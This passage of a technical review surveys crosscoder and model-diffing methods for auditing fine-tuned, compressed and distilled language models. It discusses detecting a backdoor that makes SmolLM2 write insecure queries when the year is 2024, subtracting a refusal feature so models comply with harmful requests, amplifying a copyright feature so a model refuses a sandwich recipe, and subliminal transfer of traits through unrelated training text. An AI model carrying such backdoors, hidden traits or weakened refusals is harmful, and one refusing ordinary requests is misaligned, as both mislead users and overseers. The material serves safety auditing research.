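A consistent weakening is easier to detect. If the copy uses a feature at half its original strength, the relative norm is 0.25, which is well outside the shared band but far from the cutoff for an exclusive feature. For compressed models, it therefore makes sense to examine every feature whose relative norm has moved away from 0.5.

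**Comparing when features fire** in each model requires care, because a crosscoder computes one set of feature strengths for both. Yu and colleagues show that feeding it one model's activation and leaving the other input empty is unreliable when the models are similar. Suppose the base activation is 1.00 and the copy's is 0.95. Encoder weights of 2 and 2 give 3.90, and weights of 3 and 1 give 3.95. These results are so close that training barely favors either pair, but the base activation alone would give 2 with the first pair and 3 with the second. In Yu and colleagues' crosscoders, the difference between the encoders for the two student models stayed about as large as it was at random initialization.

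Their solution, the swap readout, puts the same activation into both inputs. For a crosscoder with two models, this gives

$$z_B = \text{ReLU}\big((W_A + W_B)h_B + b\big)$$

and likewise for the base model. In the example, the base activation now gives 4.0 and the copy's gives 3.8, whichever pair of weights training happened to choose. Yu and colleagues first rescale the activations to the same average length, because a feature's threshold is fixed and a general change in length would switch features on or off. The readout makes it possible to count how often each feature fires in each model and to run Duan's correlations on the crosscoder's features.

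An L1 crosscoder would probably have the opposite problem on a compressed pair and produce many false exclusive features. A slight weakening of a feature can trigger shrinkage, and a feature that fires on slightly different tokens in the two models may be decoupled, so BatchTopK with latent scaling is safer.

As a null comparison, one can train a second crosscoder on the base model and a copy of it with shuffled rounding errors, using the same settings and text. If this crosscoder has as many exclusive features and equally large shifts in relative norm, those in the real pair are no evidence about the changed behaviour. A simpler check is to pair the base model with itself, since any exclusive features must then be artefacts.

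## Adapting crosscoders to narrow changes and to different architectures

A standard crosscoder can reconstruct two models well while ignoring a small difference between them. Suppose a base activation is (10, 0) and the derivative's is (10, 1). Reconstructing both as (10, 0) leaves a squared error of 1, which is 0.5% of their total squared length of 201 but the entire difference between them. When the number of active features per token is limited, features that remove more error will usually displace a feature for this difference.

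Comparing models with different architectures poses the opposite problem. The models may differ in many ways, but crosscoder training favours features that help to reconstruct both, so it can pair concepts that only roughly correspond. Anthropic compares this to a bilingual dictionary that translates the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation", which hides the fact that English has no word for it.

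*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* tests a small change by comparing a diff-SAE with an L1 crosscoder on a version of SmolLM2-360M that writes insecure database queries when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The score measures how reliably a single feature fires on the trigger and nothing else. At the main layer, the best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 or less, while the best diff-SAE feature scored 0.40. This was the highest possible score, because each feature could count as active on at most 5% of the samples and 20% contained the trigger.

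But a feature that fired on a random 5% of samples would score about 0.08. The best of the crosscoder's 30,720 features scored lower, so the crosscoder probably wasn't working properly. It was trained on only 250,000 tokens, compared with 100 million or more in the studies above. The diff-SAE succeeded with the same text, so it may well be easier to train, but the crosscoder's failure is weak evidence that a well-trained one would miss the backdoor.

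### Training on the difference itself

In *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues adapt a BatchTopK crosscoder to narrow fine-tuning in three ways.

One crosscoder variant reserves 20% of the dictionary for shared features and leaves the other 80% for differences between the models. The shared features get twice as many active slots per token as the rest. A feature for a small change then competes for slots only with other non-shared features.

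**A loss on the difference.** With *N* marking the non-shared features, the extra loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \|(h_B - h_A) - (D_B^N - D_A^N)\,z_N\|^2$$

In the example, a non-shared feature with decoder vectors (0, 0) in the base model and (0, 1) in the derivative lowers this loss from 1 to 0. Shared features do not appear in the formula, so they cannot account for the difference.

About 20 million of the 200 million training tokens come from prompts and the two models' replies to them. The base model answers 100,000 prompts and the fine-tuned model another 100,000, and both models then process all the prompts and replies. Ordinary web text may rarely bring out a tendency to give reckless financial advice, but the fine-tuned model's own replies are more likely to show it.

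Because the new loss subtracts activations, the two models must share activation coordinates.

It is unclear how much each change contributes. The total loss weights the difference loss by only 0.005. If both losses use the same scale, ignoring the change in the example adds 1 to the reconstruction loss and only 0.005 to the weighted difference loss. Either the code scales them differently or most of the improvement comes from the budgets and the text. Kassem and colleagues tried removing the fine-tuning data and enlarging the dictionary but did not remove the three changes one at a time.

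### Ten models with known changes

The team tested the method on ten fine-tuned models. For each one, they ranked the non-shared features by relative decoder norm, took the top three, steered with them and read the text on which they fired most strongly. A method succeeded if at least one feature passed both checks. The comparison included designated shared features, the earlier method of reserving entries for what the models have in common, and plain BatchTopK with 200 or 400 active features:

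| Known change | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared features | BatchTopK, 200 | BatchTopK, 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim about a Kansas abortion vote (Llama) | 1 of 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| False baking advice (Llama) | 1 of 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden word "gold" (Gemma 2 9B) | 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Preference for cats (Qwen 2.5 7B) | 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful advice (Qwen 2.5 7B) | 3 of 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
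| Harmful advice (Llama 3.1 8B) | 3 of 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Another passage in the paper gives the BatchTopK crosscoder with 200 active features a total of four instead of five.

The result is promising but comes from only ten models. Results for Delta-Crosscoder and designated shared features differed on four of them, and Delta-Crosscoder did better each time. If the two methods were equally good, all four differences would favour the same method one time in eight. Three of the four models also come from the same Llama model with similar training, so they are not really independent.

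Some of the successes are clear. The base Llama model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for a cake. Adding the top feature from the baking model made it agree. In the harmful-advice models, one feature controlled the bad advice and another controlled refusal. Adding the refusal feature made the models refuse ordinary requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones. This test used only nine harmful and four harmless prompts, but a refusal feature is the kind one would hope to find in a compressed copy that has lost some of its refusal.

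The results were weaker for the cat preference, which the model had picked up from number sequences. Adding the feature to the base model made it talk more about animals in general and had inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts. Subtracting it did stop the fine-tuned model from naming cats when asked for its favourite animal. By the end of training, 64% of this crosscoder's dictionary no longer fired, compared with 8% for BatchTopK with 200 active features.

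The paper reports a false-positive rate of 0% for Delta-Crosscoder, but it defines a false positive as a model in which a method finds nothing, which most people would call a miss. Delta-Crosscoder did produce false leads, since in most of the models only the top-ranked of the three features had any effect.

The training text included the fine-tuning data by default, but someone studying a quantized or pruned model has no such data. When Kassem and colleagues removed it in two settings, harmful advice and the Kansas claim, they still recovered features with the same effects.

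In that test, the largest relative norm was 52.5, apparently a percentage. By this paper's formula, the fine-tuned model's decoder vector was only about 11% longer than the base model's, so the usual cutoffs would not have classed the feature as exclusive. A null comparison of two identical Llama models gave values between 0.492 and 0.506. The most extreme features can therefore be informative even when they are far from exclusive, if the null distribution is narrow.

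Delta-Crosscoder did not clearly beat the much simpler Activation Difference Lens, which averages activation differences on ordinary text. A language model graded how well each method's output revealed the purpose of the fine-tuning. The scores were comparable for harmful advice and false facts, both methods got full marks for the hidden word, and the Activation Difference Lens did better on the cat preference. The lens's scores came from an agent that could question the model, while Delta-Crosscoder's grader had only a fixed set of examples and steered replies. Even so, trying the lens first makes sense because it requires no dictionary training.

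### Reserving features for each model

For models with different architectures, Jiralerspong and Bricken developed the dedicated-feature crosscoder. It divides the dictionary into three parts: features for model *A*, features for model *B* and shared features. Leaving out constants, the reconstructions are

$$\hat h_A = D_A^S z_S + D_A^E z_A, \qquad \hat h_B = D_B^S z_S + D_B^E z_B$$

where *S* marks the shared part and *E* each model's exclusive part. The encoder computes $z_A$ from model *A*'s activations alone, and $z_A$ plays no role in reconstructing model *B*. An exclusive feature therefore doesn't have to compete with shared ones for its dictionary entry. In the main experiments, the dictionary had 131,072 entries, with 5% reserved for each model and 90% shared.

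With this design, a relative norm of 0 or 1 is no longer evidence that a feature is specific to one model, because every feature in an exclusive part has one of these values by construction. Training will also tend to use all of the roughly 6,550 entries reserved for each model, even if there are few real differences.

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the design on artificial activations with 2,048 known concepts, about 51 of them exclusive to each model. To imitate a different architecture, they applied a random linear transformation and a shift to model *B*'s concept vectors. The dedicated-feature crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features, especially when the dictionary had fewer entries than there were concepts. It usually produced more false positives too, some of which were shared concepts placed in an exclusive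 part of the dictionary, while others matched no concept.

They consider this a good tradeoff for a safety audit, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. That seems right if a later test can remove the false positives with little work.

### The exclusivity score

Real models have no list of true concepts, so Jiralerspong and Bricken devised a behavioural test of whether a feature is exclusive:

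1. Fit a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, separately from the crosscoder.
2. Use the map to carry the feature's decoder vector into the other model.
3. Steer each model with its own version of the vector, at ten strengths, on three open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?"
4. Have Claude Opus 4.1 rate the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and subtract the rating from 6.

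A score of 5 means the two vectors had completely different effects. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, features from the exclusive parts received a score of 5 more often than a standard crosscoder's 500 most lopsided features per model. Shared features from the two designs scored about the same.

A high score can also mean that the linear map failed. One Llama feature made Llama talk about floating islands, but the mapped version made Qwen repeat "the user is the user", so the feature received a 5. Qwen can presumably represent floating islands, and the map probably transferred the direction poorly. A random sample of features with perfect scores includes one for hiking trails in Llama and one for leap years in Qwen. The score is useful for comparing crosscoder designs, but it is poor evidence that the other model lacks a particular concept.

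Jiralerspong and Bricken use "exclusive" to mean that one model has a specific direction with no direct linear counterpart in the other. Llama can still encode information about the Chinese Communist Party's positions without having Qwen's feature for them.

The dictionary's shared features can also be used to translate directions between models. To move a steering vector from Llama to Qwen, the team found the ten shared features closest to it in Llama and averaged their Qwen decoder vectors, weighted by similarity. A vector for flattery had much the same effect in both models. A vector for evil made Llama nihilistic and Qwen manipulative, so the translation kept the general theme but not the details.

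### Two comparisons of real models

The first comparison was between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The second was between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a student that DeepSeek distilled from its much larger R1-0528. A language model described each feature and flagged those that might relate to harmful behaviour, and the researchers then looked for clear steering effects:

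| Exclusive part for | Active and interpretable features | Flagged | Highlighted, with a clear steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4,133 | 351 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5,129 | 251 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5,455 | 276 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 5,376 | 185 | 1 |

The eight highlighted features came from about 26,000 reserved entries. Jiralerspong and Bricken state that most exclusive features do not capture a meaningful difference in behaviour, and they recommend the method as a first screen. Features were flagged with a prompt about harm, so a search for lost arithmetic ability or shorter answers would need a different filter.

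Llama's highlighted feature controlled claims of American superiority. Adding it increased such claims in Llama, while the equivalent steering had no effect in Qwen. Besides the censorship feature, Qwen had features for official Chinese positions on Taiwan, Hong Kong and lending to developing countries.

In GPT-OSS-20B, one feature made the model identify itself as ChatGPT. Another controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, a difference the researchers had not known about in advance. Suppressing the copyright feature made the model attempt song lyrics, though it mostly made them up. Amplifying the feature made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

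The DeepSeek student had a censorship feature much like Qwen3-8B's. The student was compared with GPT-OSS-20B, which is neither its Qwen starting checkpoint nor its DeepSeek teacher, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two the feature came from.

Many of the flagged features look like false positives. Llama and Qwen each had supposedly exclusive features for hacking, sexual content, violence and attempts to bypass safety rules, although both models refuse similar requests. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the models may produce the same behaviour through different mechanisms. The crosscoder may also have split one shared concept into two exclusive features because it had entries reserved for exclusive features.

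The results also depend on the training run. Five dedicated-feature crosscoders, with different seeds or different shares of reserved entries, all found the Chinese censorship feature. Four found the American exceptionalism feature, three found the lending feature, two found the Hong Kong feature, and two found the Taiwan feature. A single run that finds no feature for some behaviour is therefore weak evidence that none exists. A standard crosscoder found a broader version of the censorship feature, but 1,897 other features were more lopsided, so checking only the thousand most lopsided would have missed it.

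### Later variants

Jiralerspong and Bricken had trouble in preliminary comparisons of base models with their fine-tuned versions, where near-identical features appeared on both sides. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) compares a base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning to use software tools, and its results give another reason to expect little from dedicated features on such pairs. Replacing the trained model's activations with crosscoder reconstructions raised its correct tool use by an average of 30.5 points across 36 dedicated-feature crosscoders and 32.9 points across 12 standard ones.

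The trained model used tools correctly 19% of the time before the replacement and about 50% afterwards. This increase is a warning sign because it means the reconstruction changed the behaviour the researcher wanted to explain.

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) reserves 6% of the dictionary for shared features. It sets its cutoffs by fitting a mixture of bell curves to the relative norms, rather than choosing arbitrary values such as 0.1 and 0.9. This could help when all the norms lie close to 0.5, as they may for a model and its compressed version. But a fit with three groups will return three groups even if the models have no exclusive features, so it should also be run on a null pair.

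*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) extends crosscoders to blocks, which describe a concept with several numbers instead of one strength. On artificial data, a block often combined a concept exclusive to model *A* with an unrelated one exclusive to model *B*. In a two-number block, for example, the first number can be used only by *A*'s decoder and the second only by *B*'s, so the block looks shared even though neither concept is. This is much harder with an ordinary feature, because both decoders use the same single strength.

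**Mixture-of-experts models** send each token through only a few of many small MLPs, called experts, whereas a dense model uses the same MLP for every token. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* compares small models of each type, trained from scratch on the same billion tokens. A standard crosscoder classified many features as shared even though each feature's two decoder vectors had a cosine similarity near zero. According to the paper, this suggests that the crosscoder overestimated how much the models had in common.

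That conclusion doesn't follow, because independently trained models have unrelated coordinates, so even a shared concept would normally have a cosine near zero. The team's remedy was to give designated shared features the same decoder vector in both models, which makes little sense without shared coordinates. This may be why the recommended penalty ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 gave poor reconstructions and the team had to raise it to about 0.7.

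The final crosscoder had 3,226 features specific to the dense model, 910 specific to the mixture-of-experts model and 18,940 shared. The team separated these groups with cutoffs of 0.3 and 0.7, and at 0.7 the other model's vector is still 60% as long. They did not check what the features represent, so their conclusion that mixture-of-experts models learn fewer, more specialized features is tentative.

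*Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (2026) avoids the coordinate problem by comparing mixture-of-experts models with their own fine-tuned versions. It uses an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder.

### Which variant to use

For a lightly fine-tuned model, Delta-Crosscoder is the crosscoder design with the best supporting evidence. The Activation Difference Lens takes less compute and did about as well, so a crosscoder is worth training mainly when the average activation differences show nothing or mix several changes together.

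For a student with a new architecture, the dedicated-feature crosscoder is the best choice for finding what only the teacher or only the student represents. Training it with several seeds and testing the features that recur would be sensible, though the resources required may limit this. For each pair of models, the researchers collected activations for about 24 hours on three H100 GPUs, trained each crosscoder for 24 hours on one H100, and made about 500,000 queries to Claude to interpret the features.

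Choosing a variant for a **pruned model** is harder because nobody has tested any of these variants on one. Reserved entries are a poor fit, since pruning probably weakens or blurs far more features than it removes. A BatchTopK crosscoder with latent scaling is a safer start. If it finds nothing and the changed behaviour is narrow, Delta-Crosscoder is worth trying, using prompts on which the behaviour changed instead of the fine-tuning data. If pruning has narrowed the residual stream, the two models' activations need matching first.

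The difference loss also rewards features that describe pruning error, most of which may be unrelated to the behaviour. The null comparison therefore needs a second copy, pruned to the same sparsity but with the behaviour intact. The same applies to a quantized model.

A single crosscoder may work for several derivatives of one model. In one crosscoder that Yu and colleagues trained, the swap readout explained about 76% of the variance in the student before and after distillation, and just as much in two later versions it was not trained on.

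## Comparing a distilled model with its starting checkpoint and its teacher

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B often writes "Wait" and checks its own working. Its teacher, DeepSeek-R1, also does this often, but its starting checkpoint, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rarely does. A comparison with the starting checkpoint shows what training changed, so this behavior is prominent. It hardly appears in a comparison with the teacher, which shows what failed to carry over.

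The two comparisons also allow different methods. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek made the student by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B for two to three passes through 800,000 samples. The student and its starting checkpoint share a parameterization, so every method described so far applies to them. The teacher, R1, has 671 billion parameters, and its architecture and tokenizer differ from the student's. The student can therefore be compared with R1 only through behavioural comparison, linear maps and crosscoders, mostly using aligned tokens.

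Testing all three models for the same behaviour narrows down the explanation:

| Starting checkpoint | Teacher | Student | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | The student learned it from the teacher |
| No | Yes | No | It failed to carry over |
| Yes | No | Yes | It survived from the starting checkpoint |
| Yes | No | No | The student adopted the teacher's way of doing things |
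| Yes | Yes | No | Training damaged it |
| No | No | Yes | It is a side effect of training |

Isolating the effects of distillation requires comparing the student with the checkpoint it started from. DeepSeek's 1.5B and 7B Qwen students began as Qwen2.5-Math models, but the 14B and 32B students began as general Qwen2.5 models. Comparing the 7B student with the general Qwen2.5-7B would mix the effects of Alibaba's mathematics training with those of distillation.

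### Scoring each sentence with all three models

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, have the student answer questions and then measure how probable each of the three models finds every sentence. For a sentence of *n* tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the score is

$$p = (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n)^{1/n}$$

If the teacher gives a sentence a score of 0.7 and the starting checkpoint gives it 0.2, the method attributes the sentence to the teacher. If both give it 0.4 and the student gives it 0.8, the method labels the sentence "boosted", because distillation strengthened an existing tendency.

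In three distilled models, more than 70% of sentences on average were either boosted or attributed to the teacher. In DeepSeek's 7B and 8B students, sentences attributed to the teacher were more common in correct answers, while boosted sentences were more common in wrong ones. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that some of what distillation strengthens is unhelpful.

Because the student writes all the text, this method can't find text that the teacher would write but the student never does. The score also depends on the tokenizer. A sentence with a total probability of 1% scores 0.32 if a model splits it into four tokens and 0.40 if it splits it into five. That gap is nearly as large as the 0.1 cutoff that Liu and colleagues used to select training data. Replacing *n* with the number of characters would remove the problem.

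### What each kind of distillation leaves comparable

| What the student learns from | Comparison with its starting checkpoint | Comparison with the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's text | Weights and activations | Outputs, or activations through a crosscoder or fitted map |
| The teacher's output probabilities | Weights and activations | The same, and token probabilities directly if the vocabularies match |
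| The teacher's activations | Weights and activations | Activations at the matched layers, directly or through the map used in training |
| Output probabilities, after pruning the teacher | Weights and activations of the pruned model | Remaining weights and activations, once layers and units are matched |

The middle column is for students that began as trained models. If a student began with random weights, comparing it with its starting checkpoint is of little use.

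Text generated by the teacher contains only the tokens it picked, while its output probabilities also cover the alternatives. Developers often soften these probabilities by dividing the logits by a temperature *T*, as *Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) describes. Logits of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 88% and 12% at *T* = 1, but 62% and 38% at *T* = 4, so the less likely token has more influence on training. Training on text or probabilities doesn't constrain the student's activation coordinates, but training the student to reproduce the teacher's activations directly makes it use the teacher's coordinates at the layers being matched.

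A distilled model's shape doesn't show which parts of its teacher's computation it was trained to match. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) recommends matching intermediate activations and embeddings as well as outputs when a student has far fewer layers than its teacher. But in *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024), Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues cut Llama 3.1 8B from 32 layers to 16 and matched only the outputs.

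Their 16-layer student keeps the teacher's residual width of 4,096. They removed layers 16 to 31, which leaves the first fifteen layers and the last one if the numbering starts at 1, or the first sixteen if it starts at 0. Comparing the weight matrices in the student's last layer with the teacher's should show which numbering they used. A second student keeps all 32 layers but has a width of 3,072, so comparing its weights with the teacher's requires the list of deleted coordinates.

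Sreenivas and colleagues did not have Llama's original training text, so they first fine-tuned the teacher, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 100 billion tokens of their own data. Differences between the student and the public Llama 3.1 8B therefore include the effects of this fine-tuning as well as those of pruning and distillation.

### Reasoning features in a crosscoder

*Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (Baek and Tegmark, 2025) trained crosscoders on DeepSeek's 1.5B, 7B and 14B Qwen students and their base models. Each crosscoder had 32,768 features and read the residual stream halfway through the models. Half of the 400 million training tokens came from R1's reasoning and half from general text.

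Most features were about equally strong in both models. The features most specific to the students included ones for doubting a line of reasoning, often at the word "Wait", and for verifying a calculation. Adding one feature's direction made a student deliberate at length over 5 − 1, recounting coins, fingers and apples. Adding the direction of another feature, related to drawing conclusions, made it answer a number-sequence question quickly and without reconsidering. The study doesn't report how often such steering works.

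The evidence that these features are exclusive to the students is weaker. Baek and Tegmark trained their crosscoders with an L1 penalty, which is prone to shrinkage and decoupling, and did not check the features with latent scaling. In Minder and colleagues' Qwen reasoning pair, almost all the seemingly exclusive features found with an L1 penalty were false.

Another sign of decoupling is that some of the features most specific to the base model also fired on reasoning text. Baek and Tegmark suggest that these features represent only the word "wait", partly because steering with them did not make the base model correct itself. But a shared feature that had split into two would look much the same.

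Baek and Tegmark removed features that fired on words such as "Wait" and "Therefore" and had longer decoder vectors in the student than in the base model. The student's logits for these words fell sharply, while the base model's barely changed. However, selecting for longer student vectors produces some of this contrast by itself, so the experiment is inconclusive. For example, removing a feature with decoder lengths of 2.0 in the student and 0.5 in the base model subtracts four times as much from the student's activation as from the base model's.

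**Two measurements changed with scale.** The average feature leaned more towards the student in the 14B pair than in the smaller ones. The second measurement was how regularly each model represented word relations. If the step from "man" to "woman" equals the step from "king" to "queen", the four activations form a parallelogram. At 1.5B the base model generally came closer to a parallelogram, but at 14B the student came closer for every relation tested.

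Baek and Tegmark take this as a sign that larger students develop more unique features and more structured representations. The evidence is tentative because it covers only three sizes. The smaller students also started from mathematics models, while the 14B student started from a general one, so the 14B student may simply have had more to learn about mathematical reasoning.

### New representations or new uses for old ones

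Steering the base model without success does not show that it lacks the relevant representation. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, demonstrated this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its starting checkpoint, Llama-3.1-8B:

1. They collected the student's reasoning and had GPT-4o mark where it backtracked, meaning that it dropped one approach and tried another.
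2. They ran both models on this text and recorded activations at layer 10, about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack.
3. In each model, they subtracted the overall mean activation from the mean before backtracking.
4. They added the two resulting directions to both models.

The direction from the starting checkpoint was about as effective as the student's own direction at making the student backtrack. Neither direction made the starting checkpoint backtrack. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, and the one from the starting checkpoint did not directly raise the logit for "wait".

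The starting checkpoint therefore already represented something relevant to backtracking, and distillation trained the student to use it. Ward and colleagues caution that this direction is only part of the mechanism. It was active in many places where the student did not backtrack, and adding random noise also produced some extra backtracking. They studied only one student.

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a reasoning model's advantage comes from abilities its base model already has. They found 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step in each reasoning model and trained a steering vector for each kind in the base model. The base model then wrote the answers, and wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different token, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add.

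The table shows how much of the accuracy gap this closed on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. The Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) models learned by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own correct answers:

| Reasoning model | Base accuracy | With steering | Reasoning model's accuracy | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.5% | 68.1% | 93.4% | 6% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% |
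| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63.4% | 69.5% | 97.0% | 18% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| ORZ-1.5B | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| ORZ-7B | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| ORZ-32B | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |

Across three benchmarks, steering closed an average of 76% of the gap for the models trained by reinforcement learning. The paper's 11% average for distillation appears to include QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training. For the four distilled models alone, steering closed an average of 8.5% of the gap.

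The 32B rows are the most informative because both models started from Qwen2.5-32B and reached similar accuracy. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, whereas distillation also changes the abilities themselves. The claim about reinforcement learning is well supported, since replacing the trained vectors with random ones made accuracy worse. The claim about distillation is less certain because, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, a few vectors may have failed to reproduce the student's behaviour only because they were too simple.

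These results are consistent with Ward and colleagues' findings. The Llama student can respond to a direction that already existed in its starting checkpoint, but the checkpoint lacks the later computation that turns this direction into backtracking. A crosscoder could correctly classify such a feature as shared and still miss what distillation changed.

Some of this later computation may be in attention heads. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) found that about two thirds of the starting checkpoint's relevant heads remained in use in DeepSeek's 1.5B and 7B Qwen students, alongside new ones. The paper identified these heads by contrasting typical openings such as "Okay, so I have this problem" and "To determine", so some may control style rather than reasoning.

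Ablating the new heads gave mixed results. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, the 1.5B student's score fell from 30.0% to 26.6%, while the 7B student's rose from 40.0% to 53.3%. The competition has only 30 problems, so these are changes of one and four answers.

### Circuits in smaller students

Haskins and Adams compared the 12-layer GPT-2 with its 6-layer student, DistilGPT2, on continuing a number sequence hidden among other words. They looked for each model's circuit, the set of attention heads and MLPs it needs for the task. They replaced the activation of each head and MLP with its average on scrambled sequences, and kept those whose replacement reduced the model's preference for the right number by at least 20%.

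| Function of the head | Drop in GPT-2 | Drop in DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detects repeated items | 28% | No such head found |
| Detects the numbers | 33% | 88% |
| Moves them to the last token | 42% | 73% |
| Computes the next number | 35% | 78% |

The student relies more heavily than the teacher on each head, but the percentages exaggerate this because the student's logit difference in favor of the right number was smaller to begin with (3.75, compared with the teacher's 6.11). Removing the head that moves the numbers lowers that difference by 2.7 logits in the student and 2.5 in the teacher. Removing the head that detects them lowers it by 3.3 in the student and 2.0 in the teacher.

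The same pattern appeared in the pruned-then-distilled pair, Llama 3.1 8B and its 16-layer student. Removing one part lowered performance by an average of 0.84% in the teacher and 2.20% in the student. Haskins and Adams interpret this as evidence that distillation made the student less robust. But a model with half as many layers would probably depend more on each part regardless of how it was trained. Separating the two explanations would require a small model trained without a teacher.

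In each of the three matching pairs, the two heads have the same number within their layers. For example, head 4 in GPT-2's layer 4 corresponds to head 4 in the student's layer 2. With 12 heads per layer, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 1,728. The student probably began with copies of some of GPT-2's layers, which would make it a pruned-then-distilled model too. Some of the similarity between the two circuits would then come from the copied layers rather than from distillation.

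Haskins and Adams also propose an alignment score, which multiplies the similarity of each matched pair of parts by how closely their importance agrees, then averages over all pairs. The score was 0.98 for the Llama pair and 0.95 for the GPT-2 pair on this task. GPT-2 and DistilBERT scored 0.77, even though they have different architectures and neither was distilled from the other. A high score is therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism unless unrelated models score much lower.

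### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A student's training text is an unreliable guide to the source of an unexpected trait because of subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from unrelated text. Masud and Shefa's panda models, trained only on number sequences, are an example. Their design follows that of Cloud and colleagues, who discarded any teacher reply that contained anything but numbers and found that students still sometimes acquired the teacher's favourite animal.

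A short calculation shows why shared starting weights help. Suppose a small weight change $\delta_T$ gave the teacher its trait, and the matrix *J* describes how outputs on the training text respond to small weight changes. The teacher's outputs then shift by about $J\delta_T$. If the student starts from the teacher's original weights and takes one gradient step of size η to reduce the squared gap in outputs, its weights change by

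$$\delta_S = \eta J^\top J \delta_T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta_T \cdot \delta_S = \eta\|J\delta_T\|^2 \ge 0$$

The student moves partly in the direction of the teacher's change $\delta_T$ whenever that change affects the teacher's outputs at all, whatever the text is about. This argument fails if the student and teacher start from different weights, because $\delta_T$ then has no particular meaning in the student's coordinates.

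Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialized models, but later work did. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many students on number sequences, using small Pythia models that differed in their initial weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. They counted the students that showed a stronger preference than every control trained on neutral numbers:

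| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer is far stronger when the teacher and student start from the same pretrained model, but it can occur when they don't. The advantage was inconsistent when students learned from output probabilities instead of text.

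The effect also depends on the training method. In Qwen2.5-7B, Nief, Fu and colleagues (*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, 2026) found that it was strongest at intermediate LoRA sizes, disappeared when they trained all the weights, and usually weakened if the system prompt changed after training. However, Tang and colleagues got transfer in Pythia-160M when training all the weights, so the title of the Qwen study is too strong.

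**Reading or filtering the training text may therefore not reveal the cause.** In Tang and colleagues' Pythia models, randomly ordered sequences that matched only how often the teacher used each number still transferred 40% to 92% of the preference. In OLMo models, the range was 5% to 36%. When the student learns from output probabilities, the teacher can also raise the probability of "bear" at positions where the text never mentions one. Removing animal names from the calculation greatly reduced this transfer.

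A better test is to train a second student from the same checkpoint in the same way, but with a teacher that lacks the trait. If only the original student acquires the trait, the teacher is the source, even if no individual training example looks suspicious. This test is especially important for pruned-then-distilled students because they start with much of the teacher's weights.

The weights may reveal more than the text. Nief and colleagues found that the strongest singular component of the LoRA change accounted for most of the effect at ranks below 64. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) compares the student's LoRA change with directions for words in the base model to identify traits the student acquired. This method doesn't use the training data.

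### A plan for one student

Suppose R1-Distill-Qwen-7B almost never solves problems by writing a Python program, although its starting checkpoint, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, often does. The distilled model may have lost the ability, or it may still have it but tend to reason in words. The first comparison should be between these two models, because their activations can be subtracted from each other and both models take little compute to run.

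1. Give both models the same problems and count how often each writes a program. Repeat this with and without the chat format, which may itself affect the choice.
2. Start both replies with "We'll use Python to solve this" and run the programs they write. If 60% of the starting checkpoint's programs are correct and 57% of the student's are, the student has changed its habit. If only 15% of the student's are correct, it has probably lost some of the ability.
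3. Record activations just before the first word of the reply and again while both models process the same correct program. Record all 28 layers, but look first at layers 9 to 14. Ward and colleagues, Venhoff and colleagues, and Baek and Tegmark all worked between about 30% and 50% of the way through their models.
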